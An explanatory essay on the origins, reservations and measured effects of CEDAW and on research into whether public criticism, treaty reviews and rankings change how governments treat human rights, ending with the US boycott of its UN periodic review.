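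At the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments drew up the UN Charter, Bertha Lutz of Brazil proposed a commission on the status of women. The US delegation objected, fearing that the commission could impose an equal rights treaty on the United States. Governments compromised on a subcommission under the Commission on Human Rights. Its chair, Bodil Begtrup, was an accredited diplomat and led the Danish National Women's Council. She often held closed meetings in her hotel room, and the group finished its first report in two weeks. She was on first-name terms with the UN Secretary-General and worked closely with the chair of the Economic and Social Council. In June 1946, that council made the subcommission an independent Commission on the Status of Women.

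Englehart and Miller argue that women like Begtrup succeeded where Paul had failed because they were both activists and officials. They also had unusual freedom. The Danish government tightly controlled Begtrup's work on refugees, since many German refugees were in Denmark, but hardly supervised her work on women. It paid attention where it had something material at stake, as the interdependence view would predict. But its indifference to her work on women left the drafting to people who cared, which may be one way a treaty can form without cross-border effects.

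The commission at first avoided a single equal rights treaty, which might have become caught up in Cold War disputes. It worked on narrower conventions, including ones on women's political rights and the nationality of married women. In 1967 the General Assembly adopted a general declaration against discrimination, which governments ignored without consequence. A UN conference in Mexico City in 1975 then called for a binding treaty. The UN had provided no money for the conference, so Ashraf Pahlavi, Iran's delegate to the commission and the Shah's twin sister, donated a million dollars. The commission wrote most of the treaty that followed.

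Some governments clearly wanted credit for supporting women, so Englehart and Miller go too far when they conclude that state interests did not drive this process. Romania's delegate introduced the motion for an International Women's Year, which the Mexico City conference marked. When Eastern European governments began planning their own conference in East Berlin, the American delegate saw how bad this would look and asked the commission to reconsider a conference it had already rejected. Lutz and her Dominican ally, Minerva Bernardino, owed their official positions to undemocratic governments that found their activism useful for looking progressive abroad. Competition for a good reputation helped the campaigners, though it does not explain why they had kept the idea of a treaty alive for fifty years.

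### What governments promised and withheld

CEDAW defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion or restriction based on sex that impairs women's equal enjoyment of their rights in politics, the economy, the family or any other field. Members must repeal discriminatory laws and ensure equality in voting, public office, education, work and health care. They must also try to change customs that treat one sex as inferior.

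Equality within marriage and the family caused the most heated debate, according to the political scientist Susanne Zwingel in openDemocracy's *The birth of gender vision*. Morocco's delegate regretted that the text did not strike a fair balance among existing legal systems and warned against "extremism". Zwingel attributes the treaty's weak enforcement to the final stage of negotiation in the General Assembly, when diplomats with no particular interest in gender replaced many of the women. Governments had left the content largely to the commission, but they took care to limit how much sovereignty they gave up. They agreed to send reports every four years to a committee of 23 independent experts, which could question them and make recommendations. The General Assembly then adopted the treaty by 130 votes to none, with ten abstentions.

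Many governments limited their commitments further by entering reservations when they joined. The United Nations' treaty register, *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women*, records these reservations, and the most important concern five provisions.

| Provision | What it requires | States with reservations include |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2 | Repeal of discriminatory laws and a policy of ending discrimination | Algeria, Bahrain |
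| Article 9(2) | Equal rights for women to pass their nationality to their children | Bahamas, Bahrain |
| Article 15(4) | Equal freedom to move and choose a home | Bahrain |
| Article 16 | Equality in marriage and the family | Algeria, Bahrain |
| Article 29(1) | Arbitration or a court ruling on disputes between members | Algeria, Argentina |

Algeria joined CEDAW, the main treaty on women's rights, but accepted Article 2 only where it does not conflict with the country's Family Code, under which a daughter generally inherits half as much as a son. This reservation allowed Algeria to keep its unequal inheritance law. CEDAW forbids reservations that are incompatible with its purpose, but Zwingel estimated in 2005 that about a fifth of members had entered such a reservation. Fewer than a tenth had formally objected to other members' reservations, and the objections had little effect.

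The order in which states joined does not fit the self-binding view well. Five of the ten current members that joined in 1980 (China, Cuba, Poland, Hungary and Cape Verde) were under one-party rule. Sweden, an old democracy, was the first of the ten, and Portugal was the only clear case of a recent move from dictatorship to democracy. But Argentina and South Africa ratified soon after military rule and apartheid ended, so some governments may have wanted to bind their successors, though CEDAW's weak enforcement offered them little protection.

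The sceptics can explain the behaviour of dictatorships more easily. According to *Compliance or Camouflage?* (2019), foreign governments that promote democracy have come to judge states partly by how they treat women, and a ruler can often advance gender equality while keeping elections uncompetitive. Appointing women to parliament threatens such a ruler much less than tolerating an opposition would. The concession may still be real even though it carries little political risk for him.

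The United States signed CEDAW in July 1980 but has never ratified it. The other UN members not party to the treaty are Iran, Palau, Somalia, Sudan and Tonga. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in 1994 and 2002, but the full Senate, where ratification needs a two-thirds majority, has not voted on it. Georgetown Public Policy Review's *Ratifying Women’s Rights*, which favours ratification, describes a conservative fear that the treaty would abolish gender roles. American campaigners have used CEDAW anyway, and in 1998 San Francisco adopted an ordinance based on it.

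In 1999 governments adopted an optional protocol that added the complaint procedure the original treaty lacked. A woman who has exhausted the remedies in her own country can take her case to the committee. The committee can also investigate grave or systematic violations, unless a state opts out of that part. An early inquiry concerned the murders of more than 300 young women in the Mexican state of Chihuahua. By June 2012, 104 states had joined the protocol, but the committee had considered only 29 complaints. More than 110 states have now joined. Sceptics would not expect so many governments to accept extra scrutiny voluntarily, although the small number of complaints meant that they gave up little sovereignty.

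### Wages, trafficking and flight

An unequal inheritance law has almost no effect abroad, but some other discrimination does have effects there. Governments made their first treaty against trafficking in women in 1904, long before they would consider a general treaty on equality. In 1906 a group of European states agreed to ban night work for women in industry, a rule that each could accept more easily if its competitors accepted it too. Nationality laws also had effects across borders, since a woman who married a foreigner could lose her own citizenship without gaining her husband's.

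Wages are the clearest example. Article 119 of the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, required equal pay for men and women doing equal work. France already had equal pay rules, and its negotiators feared that once tariffs fell, employers elsewhere would undercut French industries that employed many women, such as textiles.

Suppose a French factory pays five men and five women 10 each and has other costs of 100, so it spends 200 in all. A foreign competitor with the same workforce and other costs, but which pays its women 8 each, spends 190, or 5 per cent less. A common rule on equal pay removes that advantage, so a government can want such a rule even if it cares nothing about women abroad.

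The other members were slow to apply Article 119, and at the end of 1961 they agreed to postpone the deadline. In 1966 women at an arms factory in Herstal, Belgium, went on strike for equal pay and invoked the treaty. A Belgian lawyer, Éliane Vogel-Polsky, later brought a series of cases for Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant whose airline paid her less than her male colleagues. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that workers could rely on the article in their national courts. The rule became effective only because of strikers and lawyers, although fear of competition helps explain why governments wrote it.

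CEDAW also requires equal pay, but it has no court that can order a government to act. Germany's policy on women soldiers shows the difference such a court can make. Germany joined CEDAW with a reservation because its constitution barred women from armed service. In 2000 the European Court of Justice ruled that a general ban on women in armed posts broke European law on equal treatment at work, and Germany withdrew the reservation the following year.

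This comparison suggests that material interdependence may affect how strongly states enforce women's rights more than whether they write a treaty. The comparison is imperfect because the Community's court already existed to oversee a common market. Equal pay benefited from being part of a trade agreement that members did not want to lose, which fits Keohane's argument about linked issues.

Persecution of women also affects other countries when women flee. In October 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that authorities could grant an Afghan woman refugee status on the basis of her nationality and sex, without establishing that she faced a particular threat. The Taliban's treatment of women therefore affects the legal duties of every EU country that receives Afghan women. But few countries recognised such claims in 1979, so flight can hardly explain why governments wrote CEDAW. The treaty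 covers trafficking and nationality, which can involve other countries, but the articles that governments fought over most, on custom and the family, deal mainly with life within each country.

### How violence became part of the treaty

CEDAW does not mention violence against women. Many governments then regarded such violence as a private matter when it happened at home. In 1989 the treaty's committee asked member states to report on it. Three years later, in General Recommendation 19, the committee declared that violence directed at a woman because she is a woman, or that affects women disproportionately, is a form of discrimination. On this reading, member states had already agreed to act against such violence. A government could be responsible for a husband's violence if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

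In Price's term, the committee had grafted a new norm onto the treaty. Neither its recommendation nor the General Assembly's 1993 Declaration on the Elimination of Violence against Women was legally binding. Binding regional treaties followed. American states adopted one at Belém do Pará, Brazil, in 1994, and the Council of Europe opened the Istanbul Convention for signature in 2011. The Istanbul Convention requires its members to provide shelters, protection orders and other help for victims, and a group of experts monitors their compliance.

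One of the first tests of the new norm, which began in a non-binding recommendation, came under the complaints protocol. A Hungarian woman known as A. T. told the CEDAW committee that her former partner had beaten her for years and that she could not get a protection order because Hungarian law provided none. In 2005 the committee found that Hungary had failed in its duties under CEDAW. Four years later the norm influenced the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind governments. In *Opuz v. Turkey*, the case of a woman whose husband had repeatedly attacked her and had killed her mother, the court drew on the committee's work and ruled for the first time that a state's failure to protect women from domestic violence could amount to discrimination.

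The most thorough study of what governments did about violence against women is *The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change* (2012), by the political scientists Mala Htun and Laurel Weldon. They covered 70 countries at four points between 1975 and 2005 and scored each government's response from 0 to 10. A country could earn three points for services such as shelters, three for legal reforms, and one each for training officials, preventing violence, helping especially vulnerable groups and reforming the administration.

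Htun and Weldon found that strong feminist movements independent of governments and political parties explained the differences better than left-wing parties, women in parliament or national wealth did. International norms had more effect where these movements were strong. The movements could quote CEDAW to their governments, which had more reason to take it seriously when people at home were pressing them.

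The score counts policies rather than acts of violence, so a country could score well even if its police ignored calls for help. Movements are also hard to measure, and researchers may judge a movement strong partly because it won. But if the result is right, norm advocacy depends heavily on organised people inside the country, and concern from abroad cannot easily replace them.

### Whether women's rights improved

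Many statistical studies of CEDAW use a data set that scores women's political, social and economic rights in each country from 0 to 3 every year. For political rights, 0 means that the law guarantees women none, and 3 means that women have equality both in law and in practice, for example by holding more than 30 per cent of seats in the national legislature.

Englehart and Miller (2014), in *CEDAW Effect*, found that scores for women's political rights improved after ratification, scores for social rights improved somewhat less, and scores for economic rights did not improve. They controlled for each country's earlier score, wealth, wars and government capacity. A worldwide trend towards women's rights did not seem to explain the improvement, and giving less weight to ratifications with serious reservations hardly changed the results.

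Daniel Hill reached a similar conclusion in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010), which compared three UN treaties. CEDAW was associated with better treatment of women, while the torture convention and the covenant on civil and political rights were associated with worse state conduct. Wade Cole's *Government Respect for Gendered Rights* (2013), which covers 1981 to 2004, also found that the effect varied with the type of right. Cole suggested that some rights are easier to implement than others.

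Beth Simmons used more concrete measures in her book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), linking ratification to more equal school enrolment for girls, better access to contraception and, in some countries, more government jobs for women. The benefits were greatest in countries that were partly democratic or changing their form of government, where people had a reason to organise and some chance of success. *Disaggregating the Human Rights Treaty Regime* (2016) also links CEDAW to longer female life expectancy and higher female literacy, but finds that the benefits depend on how democratic a country is.

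Other results are less favourable. The economist Seo-Young Cho studied 126 countries from 1981 to 2007 and found that ratification by itself had no clear effect on any of the three kinds of rights. She did find better social rights where CEDAW membership was combined with a higher level of democracy. But Hill and Watson, in *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties*, built a new measure of women's rights and found that the treaty's effectiveness did not depend on democracy.

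Cause and effect are difficult to separate in all this work, because women's existing political influence could lead a government to ratify the treaty rather than result from ratification. Senk, Coulombe and Edry argue in *Women's Legislative Representation and Human Rights Treaty Ratification* that countries with more women in their legislatures are more likely to ratify human rights treaties. Comparing each country with its own earlier score reduces this problem but does not remove it.

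Reforms made before ratification create the opposite problem. Finland signed CEDAW in 1980 but ratified it only in 1986, after passing an Equality Act. Zwingel reports that the government's equality council used the treaty to argue for the law, pointing out that Sweden and Norway already had similar guarantees. A study that counts only improvements after ratification would miss this reform, although the treaty helped bring it about.

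CEDAW probably helped in at least some countries, but the evidence does not support a reliable estimate of its average effect. The evidence that it helped is strongest where both statistics and national histories show that women's organisations used it.

### Why political rights respond differently

A government can change many political rights with a single law, such as one that opens public offices to women or reserves seats for them, and outsiders can count the women who take those seats. In Pakistan, a coalition led by the Aurat Foundation, a women's organisation, used CEDAW to monitor the government and campaigned to reserve 33 per cent of local council seats for women. The military government included the quota in its local government plan of 2000. According to openDemocracy's *CEDAW*, women's groups then trained candidates, and voters soon elected more than 36,000 women to local bodies.

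Pakistan's example can be read optimistically, because women gained real positions, or sceptically, because the quota did not threaten the generals' control of national government. The law alone was also not enough, since many women would not have stood for election without training and support.

Representation in national parliaments is slower to change. Pamela Paxton, Melanie Hughes and Jennifer Green found in 2006 that countries that had joined CEDAW were no more likely than others to reach 10 or 30 per cent women in parliament. Members of parliament usually serve for several years, and parties choose many of the candidates. A country can therefore improve women's legal right to stand for election well before many more women win seats.

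Social rights include equality in marriage, divorce and inheritance, which religious leaders may regard as their own responsibility. Reservations to Articles 2 and 16 often protect existing laws in these areas. In Chile, the CEDAW committee's concern about deaths from unsafe abortions caused outrage in the national media. The government's women's agency turned to less controversial issues such as sex education, while independent women's groups continued to campaign on abortion. Htun and Weldon have argued elsewhere that policies that challenge religious doctrine face different opponents than other policies do. This helps explain why a government may act against domestic violence but leave family law unchanged.

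Economic rights depend on employers as well as the state. A government can ban unequal pay by passing a law, but it needs inspectors and courts to enforce the ban, and women who care for children may still be unable to take a job. Childcare and paid leave cost money every year, while reserving seats in a parliament costs very little. But Englehart and Miller may also have found no effect partly because of how they measured economic rights. Gahagan argues in *Breaking Barriers* that CEDAW has shrunk the informal economy, which operates outside official regulation, by lowering legal barriers to women's employment.

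### Opponents and attempts to leave

Opponents of women's rights norms have also organised internationally. Roggeband (2019), in *International women's rights*, traces the present coalition to the mid-1990s, when the Vatican sought support from Libya and Iran before a UN population conference in Cairo. At the 1995 women's conference in Beijing, conservative governments and religious groups kept sexuality rights out of the final documents. The coalition later included the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, the United States under George W. Bush, and Christian groups in North America, Europe and Russia. Its members all believed that men and women have different roles, though they disagreed about much else.

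They also used the human rights language that many of them had once rejected. The Universal Declaration calls the family the natural and fundamental unit of society and says that everyone has a right to life. Opponents of abortion and of wider changes in family law cite these passages against the CEDAW committee's interpretations, so both sides can use grafting.

The Istanbul Convention has become a particular target. Bulgaria's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that it was incompatible with the constitution, and parliaments in Slovakia and Hungary rejected ratification in 2020. Türkiye had been the first country to ratify it, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan withdrew the country in 2021. Poland's conservative government also took steps towards leaving, but its successor abandoned them.

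Latvia nearly left the convention eighteen months after it took effect there. In late October 2025, its parliament voted 56 to 32 to withdraw, according to Euronews' *Protesto em massa contra a potencial saída da Letónia* (2025). Supporters of withdrawal said the treaty promoted "gender ideology". President Edgars Rinkēvičs sent the law back, warning that Latvia would be the first EU member to leave an international human rights treaty, and at least 10,000 people protested in Riga. Parliament then left the matter to its successor, elected in October 2026. The new parliament could drop the question or reopen it, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026). Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs has suggested a consultative referendum.

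The dispute extends beyond protecting women from violence to how the convention defines gender. According to Daily Baltic's *Latvia’s next parliament to revisit Istanbul Convention dispute* (2026), a representative of the National Alliance, a nationalist party, said that it supported the convention's protective measures but could not accept its definition of gender. In Krasner's terms, the party accepted many of the rules but rejected one of the principles behind them. If Latvia left the convention, it would still be bound by an EU directive on violence against women, which it must put into national law by June 2027. A government that wanted to bind its successors could do so more firmly through EU law than through the convention, because Latvia would lose much more by leaving the EU.

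The United States has also moved away from the UN's work on women. In January 2025 it rejoined the Geneva Consensus Declaration, a statement by governments that reject an international right to abortion. A year later, President Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including UN Women, the UN's main agency for gender equality, and the UN Population Fund, which supports maternal health and family planning. These decisions reduced political and financial support for bodies that help women to use CEDAW, but did not end any other state's obligations under the treaty.

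Afghanistan ratified CEDAW without reservations in 2003, less than two years after the Taliban's first regime fell. If the government of the time hoped to bind its successors, the attempt failed in practice. Afghanistan has not withdrawn from the treaty, but since 2021 the Taliban have barred girls from secondary school and women from most public life. The treaty gave Afghan women a legal claim against the Taliban, but no domestic court or institution that could enforce it.

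Foreign governments have since tried to use that claim. In September 2024 Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands announced that they would hold Afghanistan responsible for violating CEDAW, a rare kind of challenge. Under Article 29, they must negotiate and then offer arbitration. If the two sides cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, the case can go to the International Court of Justice. The four governments can use this procedure only because Afghanistan's 2003 government, unlike those of Algeria and Argentina, did not exempt its country from Article 29. Germany has a material interest in the case because it has received many Afghan refugees, but a ruling is unlikely to reduce the number of people who flee, so moral concern probably explains more of the four governments' action.

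## Whether public scrutiny moves states that resist examination

The governments that accuse Afghanistan of violating CEDAW may eventually be able to take their case to court. Critics of most other governments can only ask questions, publish their findings and hope the publicity hurts the government. Political scientists call it naming and shaming when critics publicise a government's abuses and demand that it stop.

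Governments can resist scrutiny in several ways. They can call the treatment of their own people an internal matter protected by sovereignty. They can keep investigators out, as North Korea has done with every UN special rapporteur appointed to report on the country. They can send reports to a treaty committee years late, so that its members discuss old events. They can dispute the facts, as Argentina's military rulers did in the late 1970s when they suggested that people their forces had abducted had gone abroad or into hiding. They can also accuse their critics of bias.

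### From denial to concession

In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp, Kathryn Sikkink and their contributors compared countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe to explain how this resistance sometimes gives way. They proposed a five-phase "spiral model", which extends the boomerang, in which local activists seek help abroad, into repeated rounds, each of which can strengthen the activists.

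In the first phase, the government represses its opponents and little information gets out. Once foreign campaigners publicise the abuses, the government moves to denial, rejecting both the charges and the right of outsiders to make them. Risse and his colleagues count denial as a kind of progress, because a government that felt no pressure would not bother to reply. If the pressure continues, the government makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few well-known prisoners, hoping its critics will lose interest. In the fourth phase, it accepts the norm as valid, ratifies treaties and changes its laws. In the last phase, it mostly follows the rules.

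Morocco, one of the countries in the book, went through several of these phases. For years, officials denied the existence of Tazmamart, a secret desert prison where King Hassan II's government held soldiers after two failed coups. Prisoners' relatives, Amnesty International and writers in France campaigned against it. The king set up a human rights council in 1990 and closed the prison in 1991, and Morocco ratified the torture convention in 1993. In 2004, the king's son created a truth commission to examine the abuses of earlier decades. But human rights groups kept reporting torture, especially after the 2003 Casablanca bombings, so Morocco had accepted the norm without fully obeying it.

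The concessions matter most in this account because they can have effects the government did not intend. A released prisoner can describe what happened to him, and activists can petition a human rights council that the king created to impress foreigners. A government that has praised human rights to foreign audiences also finds it harder to dismiss them as a foreign idea when its own citizens invoke them. But the government can still crush the activists before they are strong enough to use these opportunities.

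The model draws heavily on the 1980s and 1990s, when dictatorships were falling in many regions for many reasons, so outside pressure may get credit for changes that would have come anyway. In a second volume, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), Risse, Ropp and Sikkink acknowledged that they had explained why governments commit themselves better than why they comply. They added five conditions that make compliance more likely:

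- The government is democratic.
- It controls its territory and its officials.
- The decision to comply lies with a few people at the centre, rather than with thousands of police officers or village courts.
- It is materially vulnerable, for example because it depends on foreign aid.
- It is socially vulnerable, meaning that it wants acceptance from states that condemn the abuse.

The conditions make the model more realistic but harder to test. Social vulnerability is especially difficult to measure before a government gives in, and a researcher who infers it from the outcome cannot then use it to explain that outcome.

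### Who supplies the information

The pressure in the spiral model can come from sources that differ in how critics learn what a government does and in what the government loses by refusing to help them.

| Form of scrutiny | Who supplies the information | What a government risks by not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review a government's own report | The government, with local groups adding "shadow reports" | A public record of overdue reports, and possibly a review without its side of the story |
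| Other governments review it | The government, UN offices and campaign groups | Criticism from other states |
| Campaigners accuse it | Victims, witnesses and the campaigners' own researchers | The chance to correct the facts before publication |
| An outside body grades or ranks it | The publisher, using officials, news reports and campaigners | A lower grade, and sometimes aid or investment |

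Campaigners and the publishers of rankings can go ahead whatever the government does. The two kinds of official review depend more on its consent, but they also require it to send officials to answer in public. By attending, a government accepts, at least for that session, that outsiders may ask about its domestic conduct.

### What governments do after critics shame them

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical study of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She measured three sources of criticism: press releases and background reports by Amnesty International, articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights. She also gave each country a yearly score from 0 to 3 for how many of these sources had criticised it.

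She measured conduct on two scales. The first, from 0 to 8, covers political terror, which includes killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The second, from 0 to 6, covers violations of political rights, such as abuse of elections. She then tested whether criticism in one year predicted conduct in the next, controlling for past abuse, wealth, population, war, democracy and treaty membership.

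The overall political terror score rose slightly after criticism by Amnesty, while the other measures of criticism showed no clear effect. The results for torture were worse, though the difference was small. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a 0.047 increase in a country's torture score, on a scale from 0 to 2, so a country condemned by all three sources would score about 0.14 higher than one condemned by none. Terror was still higher five years after the criticism. Abuses of political rights, however, tended to decline. The decline was too uncertain to count as a finding in her basic analysis, but it was clearer three years later.

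Hafner-Burton suggests that some leaders can change an election law more easily than they can stop policemen and prison guards from beating people. Others may offset a reform with another abuse, such as holding the election that foreigners demand and then using violence to win it. Publicity may also encourage the opposition, which a frightened government then attacks. Neither democracies nor countries that had ratified the relevant treaties behaved better than other countries after criticism.

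Her results do not prove that criticism causes torture. Campaigners choose their targets, and if they speak out when they see a crisis coming, violence will follow their reports even if the reports have no effect. Their choices also depend on more than the severity of abuse. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for terror, but only three of them were among the ten countries Amnesty targeted most intensely, a group that included Britain and the United States. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this selection using facts that should predict criticism but not repression, such as how often a country missed votes in the UN General Assembly, but she warns that the correction worked poorly for terror.

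Measurement is another difficulty, because the terror scores come from US State Department reports, and a campaign that exposes hidden torture could make the next report harsher. Her analysis allows for differences between years, so a worldwide tightening of standards, like the one Fariss described, should not distort it much, but it cannot remove the effect of closer attention to one country.

An average across 145 countries may also hide places where criticism helped. In *Shaming and Blaming* (2012), Murdie and Davis collected data on criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations. They found that criticism alone was not enough, but that governments' conduct improved where it was combined with human rights organisations working inside the country, with pressure from other governments, organisations or individuals, or with both.

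This is close to what the spiral model predicts, and it may explain why Hafner-Burton found so little benefit. But human rights organisations can usually work only where a government tolerates them. Such a government may already have been more open to reform, so some of the improvement might have happened without them.

### Reviews by experts and by other governments

*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons 2018) found that states' self-reporting to the CEDAW committee had a positive and statistically significant effect on women's rights. Some of the states that drafted the torture convention in the early 1980s had doubted this kind of procedure, arguing that self-policing had "not been entirely successful". Most earlier studies had compared countries before and after ratification, as if a treaty worked or failed at once. Creamer and Simmons instead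 reconstructed the history of states' reports and the committee's reviews, and estimated the cumulative effect of going through the process repeatedly.

They attribute this mainly to domestic politics. Local organisations supply the committee with information, the national press reports its criticism, and members of parliament take up its recommendations. A minister may care little about the committee's 23 experts in Geneva but a good deal about newspaper coverage at home. If the committee asks the minister why daughters inherit half as much as sons, a newspaper can print the question and an opposition politician can ask it again.

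In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter* (2019), Creamer and Simmons found evidence that reporting to the Committee Against Torture also reduced torture, again with signs that local groups, journalists and legislators were active. In *The Proof is in the Process* (2020), they add other ways reporting may help. Officials may absorb the norms they have to write about, or learn how to carry them out, and the committees' work helps develop the law.

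These results are more encouraging than those of most research on ratification, but selection is still a problem. Governments planning reforms have good news to report, while those fighting a civil war or jailing their critics are likely to miss their deadlines. A history of regular reports may therefore partly reflect a government's willingness and ability to improve.

Review by other governments is a newer practice. The UN created the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) in 2006 because its Commission on Human Rights had lost credibility, partly because some members had sought seats to shield themselves from criticism. Under the UPR, every UN member goes through the same review about every four and a half years. The government under review presents a report, and other states then share 140 minutes to comment and make recommendations. The government must state publicly which recommendations it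 accepts.

*The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) analysed 41,066 of these recommendations and ranked them by how much they demanded, from praise and requests for minimal change to calls for specific changes in behaviour.

| What the recommendation asked for | Share that governments accepted |
|---|---|
| Little or nothing, such as sharing good practice | 96% |
| General action, such as engaging with an issue | 84% |
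| A change in behaviour | 56% |

Governments made milder recommendations to states they were politically close to. Terman and Voeten measured closeness by how similarly two states voted in the General Assembly, and found that an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between pairs of states, made recommendations milder by 0.13 on a three-point scale. Tunisia's review in 2008, less than three years before an uprising overthrew its government, is an extreme example. More than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated it on its record. Japan, an aid donor, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided mentioning torture and free expression.

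When friends did criticize, governments were also more likely to accept their recommendations. With content and severity held constant, the same increase in closeness made a government 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, and 8 points more likely for the most demanding ones. Governments were about 5 points more likely to accept a recommendation from a country that sold them arms. The results for formal military allies and aid donors were less consistent.

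Terman and Voeten attribute this to what a government can infer from the criticism. It can dismiss an enemy's complaint as propaganda, and may look weak if it gives in. When a friend complains, the government learns that continuing the abuse could damage a relationship it values. They conclude that the politics of the review, which critics see as its main defect, is probably the source of whatever influence the review has.

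Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, and Terman and Voeten did not measure what governments did afterwards. They cite a calculation by the organisation UPR Info that, two and a half years after a review, governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of the others. The gap could mean that acceptance creates pressure to act, or that governments accept what they already intend to do. Friendly states may also be better at recommending things that the government finds acceptable, in ways that a three-point scale doesn't capture.

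### Grades and league tables

A ranking lets a minister quickly compare a country's complicated record with its neighbours'. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the yearly report in which the US State Department has graded governments on their efforts against human trafficking since 2001. The best are in Tier 1 and the worst in Tier 3, with a "watch list" for those at risk of falling to Tier 3. Kelley and Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when they were on the watch list.

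Besides being shamed, a government in Tier 3 can lose some American aid. The United States also has unusual power to make others care about its opinion, and Terman and Voeten cite this study as evidence that a ranking's influence depends on the status and credibility of whoever produces it. A private organisation that published the same grades might have much less effect. A government can also easily show an American embassy a new criminal law, but the law may not change the number of people whom traffickers exploit.

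Governments can also try to raise their ranking without changing their conduct. In 2021, the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries' business regulations, after investigators found that its staff had changed data in ways that improved China's position. The episode is good evidence that governments care about rankings, but it is also a reason to be wary of using them.

### Backlash

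Some researchers think public scrutiny can backfire. Snyder (2019) argues that social science offers weak support for relying on shame to advance human rights, and that the theory behind it is even weaker. He cites the first Trump administration's policy of separating asylum-seeking parents from their children, which drew intense criticism with unimpressive results. In his view, people who feel that outsiders despise their group tend to respond with anger, which political leaders can use to rally support.

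Rochelle Terman puts more weight on who criticises whom. In an essay for Public Seminar, she recalls that the American senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned dissident. Some people in China responded by proposing a "Snowden Street" address for the American embassy in Beijing, named after the man who had exposed American surveillance. Cruz's proposal may have pleased his voters, but it gave Chinese officials no reason to release Liu.

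In the ten-state illustration, suppose that a government gains domestic support worth 2 by defying foreigners. Once four states have reformed, it loses only 2 by refusing, instead of 4. It would lose 3 by reforming, so it refuses. The critics have made reform less attractive, even though the government still loses something from their disapproval.

Survey experiments can test part of this argument because researchers randomly assign who reads about foreign pressure. In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit combined such an experiment in Israel with a study of how Israelis reacted to the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from West Bank settlements. They found that the decision increased support for hardline policies and hostility towards Europe. In the experiment, people were likely to support concessions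 only if a key ally imposed a complete boycott.

Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found a different reaction in the United States. In their experiments on the Paris climate agreement, published in 2022, criticism from foreign countries made Americans more likely to support keeping the country's commitments. The two studies are not directly comparable, since labelling is an economic measure and most Israelis see the West Bank as a matter of national security. Together, they suggest that foreign criticism can provoke a backlash but does not always do so. Neither shows what a government would do, especially one that does not depend on public opinion.

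Defenders of shaming reply that an angry reaction may be temporary, since in the spiral model governments denounce their critics before they concede anything. They are right to warn against judging too early, but the same argument could excuse almost any failure, and Hafner-Burton found no clear reduction in terror even ten years after the criticism.

Another reply is that critics have audiences besides the accused government. Other states may learn which conduct will bring criticism and be deterred from it. Studies of how one government responds to criticism of its own conduct will miss any such effect. Allies who say nothing also signal what they will tolerate. Terman and Voeten suggest that Saudi Arabia may feel freer to commit abuses because its partners tolerate them.

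In UChicago News' *When does shaming work*, Terman argues that leaders who want results should criticise friendly states and accept the risk to security and trade. Condemning an adversary is easy and often popular at home, so governments mostly shame adversaries, even though this is least likely to help.

### The empty chair in Geneva

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) depends on every state taking part, including those with the worst records. Until recently they all did, even North Korea. The United States did not attend its own review on 7 November 2025. The UN Human Rights Council, which runs the UPR, rescheduled the review for 10 November 2026, and the United States was absent again.

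Foulkes (2026) reports in *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* that no country other than the United States has failed to appear for its U.N. human rights review twice. Israel missed its review in early 2013, in protest at what it called bias, but took part later that year. According to The Insider's *США стали первым государством, полностью отказавшимся от проверки в ООН* (2026), Nicaragua went through its review in 2024 but refused to attend the meeting that adopted the results.

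The American government attacked the UN Human Rights Council rather than disputing particular findings. According to CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026), a State Department spokesperson called the Council an "irredeemable body" that promotes anti-American rhetoric and said that taking part would imply support for its work. The United States had also left the Council during Donald Trump's first term but still submitted a report for its review then, whereas this time it submitted none. C-Fam's *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System* (2025) reports that American diplomats stopped contributing to the reviews of other countries on the day of Trump's second inauguration.

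That second withdrawal may do more damage than the first. If governments listen most to their friends and arms suppliers, American recommendations were probably among the more influential ones, and dozens of governments no longer receive them.

The Council had few ways to respond because its rules require the country under review to take part. It regretted the "continued non-cooperation" of the United States, called on it to return, and moved the review again, to a session on 18–29 January 2027. Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* (2026) says members adopted the decision without a vote. Rights groups would like the Council to go ahead without the United States. Foulkes reports that UN insiders fear this would encourage other governments to stay away and leave campaigners with nobody to hear their evidence.

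Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) argues the opposite, that a refusal without consequences also encourages imitation. Human Rights Watch wants the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to brief the Council on the American record in March 2027. Diplomats told CNA that few states want to confront Washington, and one described the prevailing view as leaving the door open and hoping that the Americans "come back in two years". The European Union said only that it regretted the decision. The case fits Terman's argument well, since the governments whose criticism might matter most to the United States are its allies, and they have much to lose by criticizing it.

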